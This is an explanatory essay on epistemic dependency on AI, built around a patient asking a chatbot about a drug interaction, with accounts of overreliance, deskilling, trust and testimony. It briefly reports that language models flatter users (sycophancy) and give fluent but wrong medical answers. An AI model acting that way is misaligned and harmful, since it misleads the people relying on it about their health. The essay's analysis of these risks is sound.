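# Epistemic dependency on AI systems, and why it can grow as capabilities increase

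## What it means to depend on an AI system for knowledge

Epistemic dependency on AI systems is a lasting condition in which a person or group can no longer readily check, replace or do without an AI system as a source of knowledge or judgement. Philosophers have long asked when it is right to believe something on another's word, and psychologists and computer scientists have more recently studied how people use the output of machines. The study of epistemic dependency draws on both. Much of the current interest comes from a worry that the condition may worsen as AI systems become more capable.

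A patient who takes verapamil, a blood pressure drug, might be prescribed the antiviral Paxlovid for COVID-19 and ask a chatbot whether she can take both. Pharmacy researchers at Long Island University put this question to ChatGPT, which answered that the combination would have no ill effects, according to Deseret News (2023). In fact, the two drugs can interact, and the known effects include drops in blood pressure that cause fainting and dizziness. One of the researchers warned in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from ASHP, an association of American pharmacists, that a patient who does not know of the interaction may suffer a preventable side effect.

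That chatbot was from 2023, and a current one may well get this pair right. But the patient still doesn't know enough pharmacology to check the answer, so if she believes it, she does so because the chatbot supplied it. This is *epistemic dependence*, which means holding a particular belief because a source supplied it, without being able to check it adequately oneself. She depends on the chatbot in this way whether its answer is true or false.

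Many people are in her position. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says over 40 million people a day consult it for health information (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). In a survey by the prescription-discount company SingleCare, 34% of those who had used AI for questions about medicines said they had checked drug interactions with it, though the figure is rough because the company ran the survey itself.

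### Most knowledge already rests on other people

Without a chatbot, the patient would have asked a pharmacist, and she could not have checked the pharmacist's answer either. The philosopher John Hardwig named this ordinary condition in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

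Hardwig considers a layperson, B, who believes some claim *p* on the word of an expert, A. B has no evidence for *p*, but has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p*, because B has grounds for thinking that A carried out the necessary inquiry. B may lack the competence to carry out the inquiry, may be unable to judge the evidence it produces, and may not even understand how that evidence bears on *p*. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational. He also thinks experts depend on other experts in the same way, and describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was reached.

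Someone who relies on an expert can't escape that reliance by checking the expert. A patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally need a doctor's knowledge to find out whether she is right. She can ask other physicians about him, but then she relies on their judgment as well.

So dependence in itself is hardly an objection to AI. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point and ask what would justify trust once people get their knowledge through AI agents that in turn draw on other AI agents. Hardwig's formula is awkward to apply here. The patient trusts her pharmacist because she believes the pharmacist studied pharmacology, but it is much less clear what would count as a chatbot having done the inquiry.

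### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text, and often on images and code as well. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values, called parameters, until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. Marchal and colleagues explain that the parameters come to store a vast amount of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions. Developers then tune the model further to make its responses useful. To answer the patient, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It does not look up the two drugs in a table of interactions unless the developer has attached a tool for that. ChatGPT, for example, runs a web search for health questions, according to OpenAI's Adam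 Fry in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI*. The model learns fluent, assured prose from all of its training text, but the fact about verapamil may appear in very little of it, so a wrong answer can have the same style as a right one. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, which *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* defines as fluent content that seems genuine but is factually incorrect. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing mimic the marks of an expert. A pharmacy student who is guessing tends to hesitate, and the listener notices, but language models do not reliably give that signal.

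### Relying, trusting and deferring

If the patient reads the answer and swallows both tablets, she has relied on it. *Reliance* is acting or believing as if a source's output were correct, whatever one's attitude to the source. She may think poorly of chatbots but have been too tired to ring anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues separate behaviour from attitude for a similar reason. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so how much they trust it does not reliably predict how they use it.

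*Overreliance* is accepting a source's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. Some researchers also use the word for handing over tasks that people ought to have kept. A patient who accepts an AI system's wrong answer about her medication has overrelied on it if she could have phoned a pharmacist. If every pharmacy was shut, she had to decide at once and her own guess would have been no better, she was dependent on the system but did not overrely on it. The opposite failure is *underreliance*, as when a patient ignores a correct warning because it came from a machine.

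*Trust* is reliance plus a further attitude, and philosophers disagree about what that attitude is. Candidates include expecting goodwill, expecting the other party to keep a commitment, and no longer questioning the source. The patient relies on her bathroom scales, but she would probably feel let down if her pharmacist of twenty years gave her a careless answer, which suggests that she did more than rely on the pharmacist.

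When a pharmacist tells someone not to combine two drugs, the pharmacist is giving *testimony*, which means telling another party that something is true. Philosophers treat testimony as a source of knowledge. They disagree about whether a chatbot can give it, partly because some deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything.

*Deference* is adopting a source's judgement in place of one's own because one thinks the source is more likely to be right. Two views differ on how far it should go. Suppose the patient dimly remembers an uncle who fainted on a similar pair of drugs. According to *preemption*, an authority's judgement should replace her own reasons, so she should set the memory aside if she has good grounds to treat the source as an authority. The rival view is that she should consider the memory along with the source's answer, though she may give the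 memory very little weight.

### Three tests for dependency

The patient is not dependent in a lasting way, because she asked only one question on one evening. *Epistemic dependency* is a standing condition, and a person can gradually develop it without any single belief being at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish overreliance, a failure in one instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system's processes for one's own judgement and learning. Either can arise without the other. For example, someone might take every question to a chatbot for years and, with luck, never act on a wrong answer.

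Three questions help to gauge how dependent a person has become on an AI system: whether they can check its answers, whether another source could replace it, and what they would lose without it.

Some people can check an AI system's answer more thoroughly than others. A pharmacist can judge a chatbot's answer from her own knowledge. A patient may be able to follow a link to a source, if the answer includes one and she can understand it. Asking the chatbot again is easy but gives her little information. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested whether three models could judge if a stated severity rating for a pair of drugs was correct. They used 250 cases and ran each prompt nine times. The study measured consistency as the share of repeated runs that gave the right answer, and the models scored between 31 and 43%. The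 models were small or ageing, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Still, answers that change between runs are a warning sign, but a model may repeat the same mistake every time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *epistemic integrity* for the conditions under which users and institutions can judge what is known and how well the evidence supports it. The paper argues that when those conditions erode, people not only face individual errors but also lose the practical ability to detect and contest them.

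For drug interactions, it is easy to name a replacement for the chatbot. Pharmacists use rules-based software that looks medicines up in a database, and Blotske and colleagues note that such software performs perfectly on the interactions its database contains. So the patient does not depend on the chatbot for this question, as long as she knows that a pharmacist or a checker exists and can reach one. Replacing the chatbot for everything is harder, since she may also use it for her lease, her tax return and her son's algebra, and no other single source covers all of that. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT now handles about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google does, and that people bring it questions they would once have typed into a search engine. They can still fall back on the search engine, but it is less useful to someone who has forgotten how to sift its results.

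Withdrawal matters most for organisations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. According to the paper, people must be able to reverse the delegation in practice, not just have a nominal right to do so. Independent fallback systems, tested procedures for switching over and staff who have kept their expertise all make an interruption less disruptive. If the AI became unavailable, the patient using a chatbot would lose only the time it takes to make a phone call, while a clinic that had let its pharmacists go and ran every prescription through a model would lose its safety check.

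The tests can give different results. Most people cannot check a weather forecast in advance, but they have several forecasters to choose from. A programmer might be able to check every line of code an AI system writes and still be unable to meet her deadlines without it. The bad case is when all three tests come out badly, because an error would then be hard to notice, and anyone who did notice it would have no alternative to turn to.

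### Offloading, deskilling and skills never learned

One way people get from asking a single question, as the patient did, to the clinic's predicament is by losing skills or never developing them. *Cognitive offloading* is handing a mental task to an outside aid to save effort. People do this when they write shopping lists, and pharmacists do it when they use software to check for drug interactions, which is better than trying to memorize every pair of drugs. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, as when a pharmacist relies on the software for years and can no longer spot a risky prescription at a glance. A student who has asked a chatbot every such question since her first week of lectures may never have developed that ability.

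Two measures help distinguish harmless offloading, deskilling, and never acquiring a skill. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does with the AI, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does without it. In harmless offloading, assisted performance rises and unaided performance stays the same. In deskilling, unaided performance falls over time. It doesn't fall when someone never acquired the skill, so the student has to be compared with students who learned without the chatbot, not with her earlier self. The pharmacist may only need practice to recover, while the student needs to be taught by somebody who still has the skill.

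Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with the calculator, which has probably made many people slower at mental arithmetic. They accept that this loss is of little concern, because the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They think language models differ in two ways. The models are not yet reliably correct across the range of things people use them for, and the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement, are the ones people need to evaluate information in general, including the models' output. The first concern weakens as models improve, but the second does not obviously weaken, and it bears directly on the checking test.

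### Two senses in which capabilities increase

Increasing capabilities usually means that AI systems become more accurate, cover more subjects and carry out longer tasks. Consumer chatbots are already fairly accurate on questions about medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* measured answers to four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs and found an average accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. A patient who checked answers of that quality would find most of them right, and might sensibly conclude that checking wasn't worth the time. She would then be less likely to catch the remaining errors. As the AI's answers improve, she also has less reason to keep up other ways of finding answers.

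People's capabilities can also increase when they get aids that let them do more. The chatbot's designers might attach an explanation to each answer, or a clinic might offer patients a tutoring program or a short course on how language models go wrong. A *capability-enhancing intervention* is any change meant to let people achieve more, whether it improves the AI or gives people aids like these. Whether an aid reduces dependency depends on what it does. An explanation of why two drugs are safe together might help a patient see that the answer doesn't account for her blood pressure, or it might only make a wrong answer more convincing. Tutoring might teach her something about her medicines, or it might become another thing she can't manage without. Either kind of intervention can raise assisted performance while unaided performance rises, stays the same or falls, and people may not notice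 which as long as the AI remains available.

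## Philosophical accounts of whether an AI can be trusted or give testimony

The patient who asked a chatbot whether she could take verapamil with Paxlovid had no way to judge the answer herself. If she had asked a pharmacist, she could have defended relying on his answer by saying that she trusted him and that he told her it was safe. Philosophers disagree about whether she can say either of these things about a chatbot, and about how much it matters if she can't.

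### Trust and betrayal

Most of the modern debate about trust goes back to Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They relied on his habits, whereas trusting him would have meant relying on his good will towards them. Baier describes trust as accepting that other people could harm something one cares about, without expecting them to.

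People can keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Baier imagines a local shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They rely on the shopkeeper if they count on his concern for profits to make him take precautions. They trust him if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. A patient who asks a chatbot about medicines is in much the same position with the company behind it. She can reason that a company whose product sends people to hospital will lose customers, and so expect it to take care. This reliance on a motive may be well founded, but on Baier's account it is not yet trust. The chatbot itself can't be trusted in this sense unless it has a good or ill will, which few philosophers in this debate grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock,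 whose owner may feel disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed.

Good will can matter even when the answers are equally accurate, partly because trust involves discretion. Baier points out that trust usually leaves the trusted person some room to judge what looking after a thing requires. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well, and most people can tell where such limits lie. Discretion would help the patient who asked about two drugs, because a pharmacist who cares whether she faints may also ask about her blood pressure and what else she takes. A chatbot can ask too, but whether it does so reliably depends on how its developer built it, and she would have to find that out as she would with any other product.

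Many philosophers have since stopped defining trust in terms of good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem to trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest instead. On his account, a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, and so treats the other person's interests as part of his own. That seems to fit a company that wants to keep its subscribers. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can keep fantasising about them. He serves every interest that affects whether they stay, but ignores the one they don't know he is violating. A chatbot company could be in a similar position if it kept subscribers by giving them pleasing answers,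 and they never learned which answers were wrong.

Hinchman observes in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that someone can do exactly what they were trusted to do and still betray the trust, for instance by doing it only under coercion. So if Baier and Hinchman are right, even a long run of correct answers would not show that the patient had anyone to trust. It would give her good grounds to rely on the chatbot, and that may be all she needs.

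### Commitments

Katherine Hawley proposed a commitment account of trust in 2014. As Nguyen summarises it in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, to trust someone is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to fulfil it. In one of Nguyen's examples, someone passes his door at five to twelve every day, and he starts to use this as the signal to go and teach. He is only relying on them, so he can't reasonably complain if they don't appear one day, but he could if they had promised to knock. Hawley's account also handles a case that Onora O'Neill raised against Baier, in which a patient trusts a doctor purely for her professionalism. The doctor has committed herself to certain standards whether or not she likes her patients.

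A chatbot can tell a patient "I'll warn you about any dangerous combination", but it is hard to see who has made a commitment. The system may have no record of the sentence in her next conversation, and it can't be held accountable if it fails to warn her. Companies can make commitments, as other groups can, and Hawley later wrote about trust in groups. The patient could trust the developer about drug interactions if it had committed to getting them right and she had reason to think it would keep its word. But many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice makes fairly clear that the company has not made the commitment she would need.

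### Trusting a rope

Nguyen accepts that these accounts describe one kind of trust, but argues that there is another kind, which doesn't require the trusted thing to have a mind. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they examine it before each step. On firm ground, the same person trusts it and walks along thinking about something else. Climbers trust their ropes in this way, and Nguyen trusts his online calendar. This kind of trust is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

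He takes seriously the talk of betrayal that goes with this attitude, as when earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. In his view, people let such things into their own thinking and acting, and then feel betrayed by them much as they feel betrayed by a failing memory. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also extends trust to objects and surroundings, and treats it as a stance people need before they can form any justified beliefs.

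In Nguyen's sense, people can trust a chatbot. A patient who has asked one about her medicines for a year, and now acts on its answers without a further thought, trusts it as she trusts the stairs. Sanford Goldberg would say that apparent trust in a device is really trust in the people who made it, since we hold them accountable when it fails. Nguyen replies that some devices, including machine-learning systems, have become too complex for their makers to understand or control. Nguyen also argues that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope is interested in whether it will still hold after all its use, not in the manufacturer's intentions.

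The patient is in a worse position than the climber. Wear on a rope is often visible, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or interface, so the good answers that led the patient to trust the chatbot may have come from a different model.

Nguyen's account is more useful for describing how someone trusts a chatbot without question than for deciding whether she should. He defends the unquestioning attitude by arguing that people with limited minds can't question everything. That is true, but it isn't a reason to stop questioning chatbots in particular. The attitude is also hard to correct, because someone who has stopped checking loses chances to learn that she needed to check.

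### Vigilance in place of trust

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") applies Nguyen's account to AI and tries to limit the harm that trust can do. It describes a dispute between trust enthusiasts, who want developers to build trustworthy AI so that everyone can trust it, and trust sceptics, who hold that trust exists only between persons and that people merely rely on machines. The paper agrees with the enthusiasts that trust in AI is possible, but argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is. Trust should come with *epistemic vigilance*, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance doesn't include actively looking for such signs, because a person who does that has already stopped trusting.

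Vigilance of this kind works if malfunctions produce signs that the user can recognize. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report that Heersmink asked ChatGPT in March 2023 what year Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815. A reader who doesn't know that Leonardo died in 1519 would see no sign of the error. They suggest that familiarity makes vigilance harder, because a well-designed interface fades from the user's attention as a hammer does for an experienced carpenter. Current chatbots are unlikely to misdate the Mona Lisa, but the same problem arises with any error the user doesn't know enough to recognize. The verapamil answer was such an error, so the patient could have been fully vigilant in the sense of *Caveat Usor* and still have taken both tablets.

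She would do better to follow a rule based on the stakes instead of warning signs, and always call a pharmacist before combining prescription drugs, however good the chatbot's answer looks. She would then rely on the chatbot for a first opinion without trusting it, like the walker in the muddy field. But when a chatbot is nearly always right, the call seems a waste of time.

Heersmink and colleagues would place more responsibility on developers. They hold that a trustworthy system must be competent and must also signal what it is not competent to do. They recommend that chatbots link to a source whenever they present something as true, show how confident the system is, and avoid features that make them seem like people, such as emojis and the word "I". They concede that such reminders interrupt the conversational flow that helps make a chatbot useful. Some chatbots can now show links, which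 partly meets the first recommendation.

### When a hearer may believe a speaker

Accounts of trust are about the patient's attitude to the chatbot, while accounts of testimony are about what gives her a right to hold the belief she ends up with.

David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports are usually true, just as it has shown us that smoke usually comes from fire. On this view, called *reductionism*, a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking that a speaker is reliable, and her right to believe ultimately rests on perception, memory and inference. Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that this asked too much, since children believe their parents long before they can weigh anybody's record. He held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another. His successors defend *anti-reductionism*, the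 view that a hearer has a right to believe what a speaker says unless she has some reason to doubt it.

Chatbots cause trouble for the view that people have a default right to believe what they are told. In Tyler Burge's modern version, people may accept what someone presents to them as true and intelligible, because intelligible speech indicates a rational source and rational sources tend towards the truth. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the first step fails for a language model, which produces intelligible sentences without being a rational source. Reid's version has a similar problem, because it rests on a disposition to truthfulness that human speakers have by nature. One could reply that developers now train their models to be accurate, and so have deliberately built such a disposition. But users would need evidence that the training had succeeded, which is the kind of evidence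 Hume asked for. The default right therefore seems to need the support of a track record when the speaker is a chatbot.

Heersmink and colleagues think that requiring reasons for trust, as reductionism does, is only slightly safer in practice. Hearers commonly rely on signs such as confidence, consistency and articulateness, which chatbots show whether they are right or wrong. A year of answers that did the patient no noticeable harm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because she never tried most of the risky combinations and a wrong answer often has no visible effect. Test results on questions like hers, or the judgement of pharmacists who had tried the system, would be better grounds for trust. When GPT-3.5 was current, Heersmink and colleagues complained that developers kept their training data secret, so users couldn't tell which subjects it covered well. A good score on a medical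 exam was therefore weak evidence that a model would be reliable on a topic its training text barely covered.

Richard Moran thinks that treating a speaker's word as evidence misses what is special about being told something. A photograph or a footprint is evidence regardless of what anyone intended. When a pharmacist tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, he takes responsibility for that being true. On Moran's *assurance view*, this gives her a reason to believe him that observing his behaviour would not, and a right to complain if he was careless. A chatbot's answer gives her no such reason unless some person or company has taken on the responsibility.

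The usual objection is that a fool's assurance doesn't make a claim any more likely to be true. A pharmacist's assurance is usually also evidence, because a pharmacist who could lose his licence has a motive to check before he speaks. An AI company's assurance might not be, because the company could vouch freely for answers it has never tested.

Jennifer Lackey argues that people can learn from a statement if it is reliable and they have some reason to accept it, even if the speaker does not believe it. In her best-known example, a teacher who privately believes in creationism gives her class an accurate lesson on evolution because the school requires it, and the children come to know something that their teacher does not believe. This suggests that people could also learn from a chatbot, since a system with no beliefs seems no worse off than a teacher with false ones. Lackey nevertheless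 reserves testimony for persons, on the ground that persons have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives", as Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Her definition of testimony would otherwise seem to include chatbot output, because it covers any act of communication that an audience can reasonably take as conveying the information.

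That restriction has a sensible basis, because a person may lie, show off or protect a friend, and the hearer has to allow for it. It is less clear that this separates people from chatbots. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. If the patient writes that she would rather not stop her blood pressure tablets, she may have to allow for flattery in the answer as she would with an over-friendly shop assistant, whether or not the chatbot has a motive. If the reliability of the statement is what matters, excluding chatbots seems to need a further argument.

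### Whether a machine can tell anyone anything

In a 2021 discussion of machine assertion, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that machines could not understand puns, cynicism or humour, could not skilfully answer a question that came out of context, and missed small errors that a human would notice at once. They suggested calling the output of such machines "quasi-testimony". Three years later Freiman still described these differences as current, but they are now dated, since chatbots handle most jokes and abrupt changes of subject without difficulty.

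Other differences don't depend on how capable the machine is. According to Freiman, the standard theories assume that whoever gives testimony intends to give it, can answer for its quality, and can be an object of trust. He agrees that AI systems meet none of these conditions. Goldberg illustrates the second by noting that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. But Freiman still distinguishes beliefs we get from a chatbot from those we get from a thermometer, because a chatbot produces a sentence, while a thermometer gives a sign that someone has to interpret.

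Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, with three conditions. The first is that the output states a proposition or lets the audience infer one, as drivers infer from a siren that they should clear the road. The second is that an AI generates the content and an algorithm delivers it, with no human directly involved. This rules out a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads aloud a message from his brother, since the message is his brother's own testimony. The third is that receiving the output feels much like receiving the same testimony from a person. A humanoid robot speaking in a calm voice meets this condition more fully than text on a screen.

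The patient's exchange in 2023 seems to meet all three. A present-day version is harder to classify, because a chatbot that searches the web and repeats a hospital's advice word for word resembles the phone reading out the brother's message. Freiman does not say how much the chatbot would have to reword the advice for it to become the machine's testimony instead of the hospital's.

A more serious problem with the formal definition is that it doesn't require the system to be reliable. It adds a fourth condition, that the proposition be true, and counts anyone who receives an output under these conditions as obtaining knowledge. Taken literally, the definition implies that a model that correctly guessed that the two drugs interact would have given the patient knowledge, but most epistemologists deny that a lucky guess can do so. The concept is useful for classifying outputs, but it doesn't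 help the patient decide which ones to believe.

In a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues more broadly that inventing or revising concepts to fit AI does little to answer the questions people actually have about it. Bell suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier for the purpose of a particular question, much as a scientist uses a model that only partly resembles the thing being studied. The method draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science and involves identifying which similarities between the system and a person matter to the question.

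In the medicines case, the patient might start from her experience with pharmacists. She knows that one with a good record on drug interactions is worth believing, and she can apply this to a chatbot because someone can score its answers too. She also knows that a pharmacist who is unsure will usually look the answer up before risking his licence, but this doesn't carry over to a chatbot, which has no licence. Bell's approach lets her reason about the system without first settling whether it testifies, though she has to identify the relevant differences correctly.

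### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that the missing licence is the central problem. They start from the view, shared by most writers on AI ethics, that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, and add Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. According to Brandom, a person who asserts something performs an action and takes on a commitment. If I say that a coin is pure copper, I ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium, and I owe reasons to anyone who challenges me. I should also be prepared to act on what I say. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, because the child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything, because asserting is an action for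 which speakers must answer and machines can't answer for their actions. On this account, a machine's output justifies a belief only when a human vouches for it, and where nobody does, there is a *testimony gap*.

Brandom compares a person who says "that is red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may be just as accurate, but it works as a measuring instrument and makes no claim. Sparrow and Flenady liken AI outputs to the parrot's squawks. In a footnote, they consider the objection that ChatGPT, unlike a parrot, can also report that red things are coloured and not green. They reply that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible for failing to stop. The first half of this reply has weakened, since driverless cars stop at red lights and AI agents carry out tasks based on a model's outputs. Their argument therefore depends mainly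 on the second half, which relies on the premise that machines can't bear responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady defend this premise by arguing that talk of remorse and punishment makes no sense for a being without an expressive face and body. They say readers may reject this defence as long as they accept the premise for some other reason. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, hold that the outputs of AI systems have conceptual content.

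AI output can support a belief without anyone vouching for it. Brandom allows that someone who hears the parrot may infer that something red is nearby, because it reliably squawks at red things. Sparrow and Flenady similarly accept that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track the facts, and form beliefs on that basis. But the person who draws the inference has to answer for it. If somebody asks the patient why she took both tablets, she can refer them to the pharmacist who advised her, and he can defend his advice. If a chatbot advised her, saying so may excuse her, but it doesn't justify her belief. She also can't cite a record of the chatbot's reliability, because she has never collected one.

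### Reading the answer like an instrument

If a chatbot is a kind of measuring instrument, one might ask how well it works instead of looking for a speaker. *Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations, which can involve far too many steps for any scientist to follow. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers may believe a simulation's output without being able to see inside the simulation, if they have good grounds to think the process reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds: verifying the program and validating its results against the world, testing whether the results survive small changes in the set-up, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold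 that AI systems can yield justified outputs without understanding the truth or intending anything, so long as they track the truth reliably.

This is probably the most promising defence of the patient. She has very likely used a home blood pressure monitor, and no one thinks she was wrong to believe its readings just because it can't make promises. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to test it on a large set of drug pairs with known answers, varying the wording of the questions and the imaginary patients, and to have pharmacists review its mistakes. If it did well, she could believe its answers as she believes the monitor's readings. A strict reliabilist would add that she doesn't need to know about the tests, as long as the process is reliable. Others find this too generous, because a patient who just likes the chatbot's manner would then be as justified as one who has read the test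 results.

There are good replies to the comparison, and the first is an old objection to reliabilism in general. Any single answer belongs to many processes at once. The answer about verapamil came from "a chatbot answering a question", from "a chatbot answering a question about medicines" and from "a chatbot answering a question about a rarely discussed pair of drugs", and these may differ greatly in reliability. Suppose that a chatbot gets 99% of questions about common pairs right but only 60% of those about rare pairs, and that 95 of every 100 questions concern common pairs. (The figures are invented.) Its overall accuracy is then

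0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705,

or about 97%. A patient with a rare pair who goes by that figure is relying on a source that will be wrong two times in five. If the developer then makes the chatbot perfect on common pairs, the headline rises to 98% and she is no better off. So the reliability that counts is reliability on questions like hers, and this is hard for her to find out.

The second reply is that a chatbot, unlike a blood pressure monitor, answers all kinds of questions. If the patient asks a follow-up about her heartburn tablets, her question may fall outside the range that anybody tested, and nothing on the screen would show her that. Marchal and colleagues would therefore require more than accuracy. They want an AI system to distinguish established facts from speculation, to give the evidence for a claim and the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and to show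 what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as admitting the limits of its knowledge. They are referring only to behaviour, and leave open what goes on inside the system. If the chatbot did all this dependably, the patient could see the limits of its competence. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models are often overconfident and may give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer.

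Someone also has to run the tests, decide what they cover and report them honestly. Sparrow and Flenady note that even a person who has watched a machine for herself usually depends on what others say about its components and the conditions in which it works properly. Likewise, most people believe the monitor because a manufacturer and perhaps a regulator have checked that model. Computational reliabilism therefore lets the patient rely on the chatbot's answer about the two drugs without treating it as testimony, but she still depends on the testers' testimony about the chatbot.

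### Who could stand behind the answer

Sparrow and Flenady suggest that a designer, a manufacturer or perhaps a regulator might vouch for a machine. Whoever vouches for it normally needs some way of telling whether it is working properly, and standing among other people, such as membership of a professional body or a record of sound judgement. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement has observed over time that the machine is reliable, even if she can't fully explain how it works. The community that accepts her word can later stop accepting it, much as judges can overturn precedents.

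Developers know the most about their own systems, but they have trouble vouching for everything those systems produce. Jumbly Grindrod calls this difficulty an "epistemic responsibility gap". Heersmink and colleagues explain that with most instruments, at least some experts understand how they work and can assure everyone else that they are working properly. Nobody can yet say in detail why a large language model gives a particular response to a particular prompt, so no expert can vouch for everything it might produce. Another difficulty is what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which Freiman takes from Helen Nissenbaum. She observed that the people whose actions immediately cause a mishap are often not those who made the decisions behind it. A wrong answer about verapamil might involve the company that trained the model, another company that built an app on it, and the website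 that a sentence in the answer came from.

A narrower promise would be easier to keep. A developer could vouch for one version of a model on interactions among a list of common drugs, publish its error rate, and state that it vouches for nothing else. The developer would need to have tested enough answers, but wouldn't need to explain any of them. The promise would be of little use to a patient whose drugs were not on the list, but she would know to ask elsewhere.

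A deployer, such as a pharmacy chain that offers the chatbot to its customers, may be even better placed. It can limit the chatbot to questions it has tested, connect it to an interaction database and have pharmacists review a sample of the answers. It also has a reputation and a licence to lose. Marchal and colleagues argue that much of human experts' credibility comes from safeguards like these, including peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and they call for credentialing systems and verification protocols for AI. If the chain took these steps, the patient could say she believed the answer because the pharmacy stood behind it. This would satisfy Hawley's account of trust and probably Moran's account of testimony, and the testing would satisfy a reliabilist.

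Naming someone as responsible for an AI's answers doesn't by itself give people reason to believe them. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people to account for outputs that they were unwilling or unable to stand behind. If a pharmacy chain made one pharmacist sign off several hundred chatbot answers an hour, she would be blamed for errors, but her signature would give patients almost no evidence that any given answer was right. Similarly, a company that compensated every patient it harmed would be accountable in one sense, but patients would have more reason to believe its chatbot only if the prospect of paying led the company to find and fix the errors.

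Genuine vouching also requires someone who can judge the answers independently. The pharmacists who review the chatbot's advice on verapamil must be able to recognise a bad answer without asking a chatbot. If they lose that ability, the chain could keep vouching for the advice, but its assurance would be much less reliable.

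## Philosophical accounts of when deferring to a more accurate system is justified

Suppose a pharmacy chain tests its chatbot on thousands of drug pairs, publishes the results and takes responsibility for the answers. The patient now has good grounds for relying on it, whatever philosophers decide about trust and testimony. But she may already think Paxlovid is safe to take with her verapamil, because she took verapamil with a different antiviral last year and felt fine. The chatbot's answer is that the combination is unsafe. If the chatbot is more accurate than she is, she has to decide whether to drop her opinion or give it some weight.

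### Hardwig's case against thinking for oneself

Hardwig argues that where experts have studied a question at length, a layperson should usually not make up her own mind. He even rules out the compromise in which a patient reads a little about her illness and then diagnoses herself. Immanuel Kant made "think for yourself" one of his basic rules for avoiding error, and many people still regard independent judgement as the core of being rational, but Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. He argues that someone who followed it on every subject would have time to inquire properly into very few of them, so she would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

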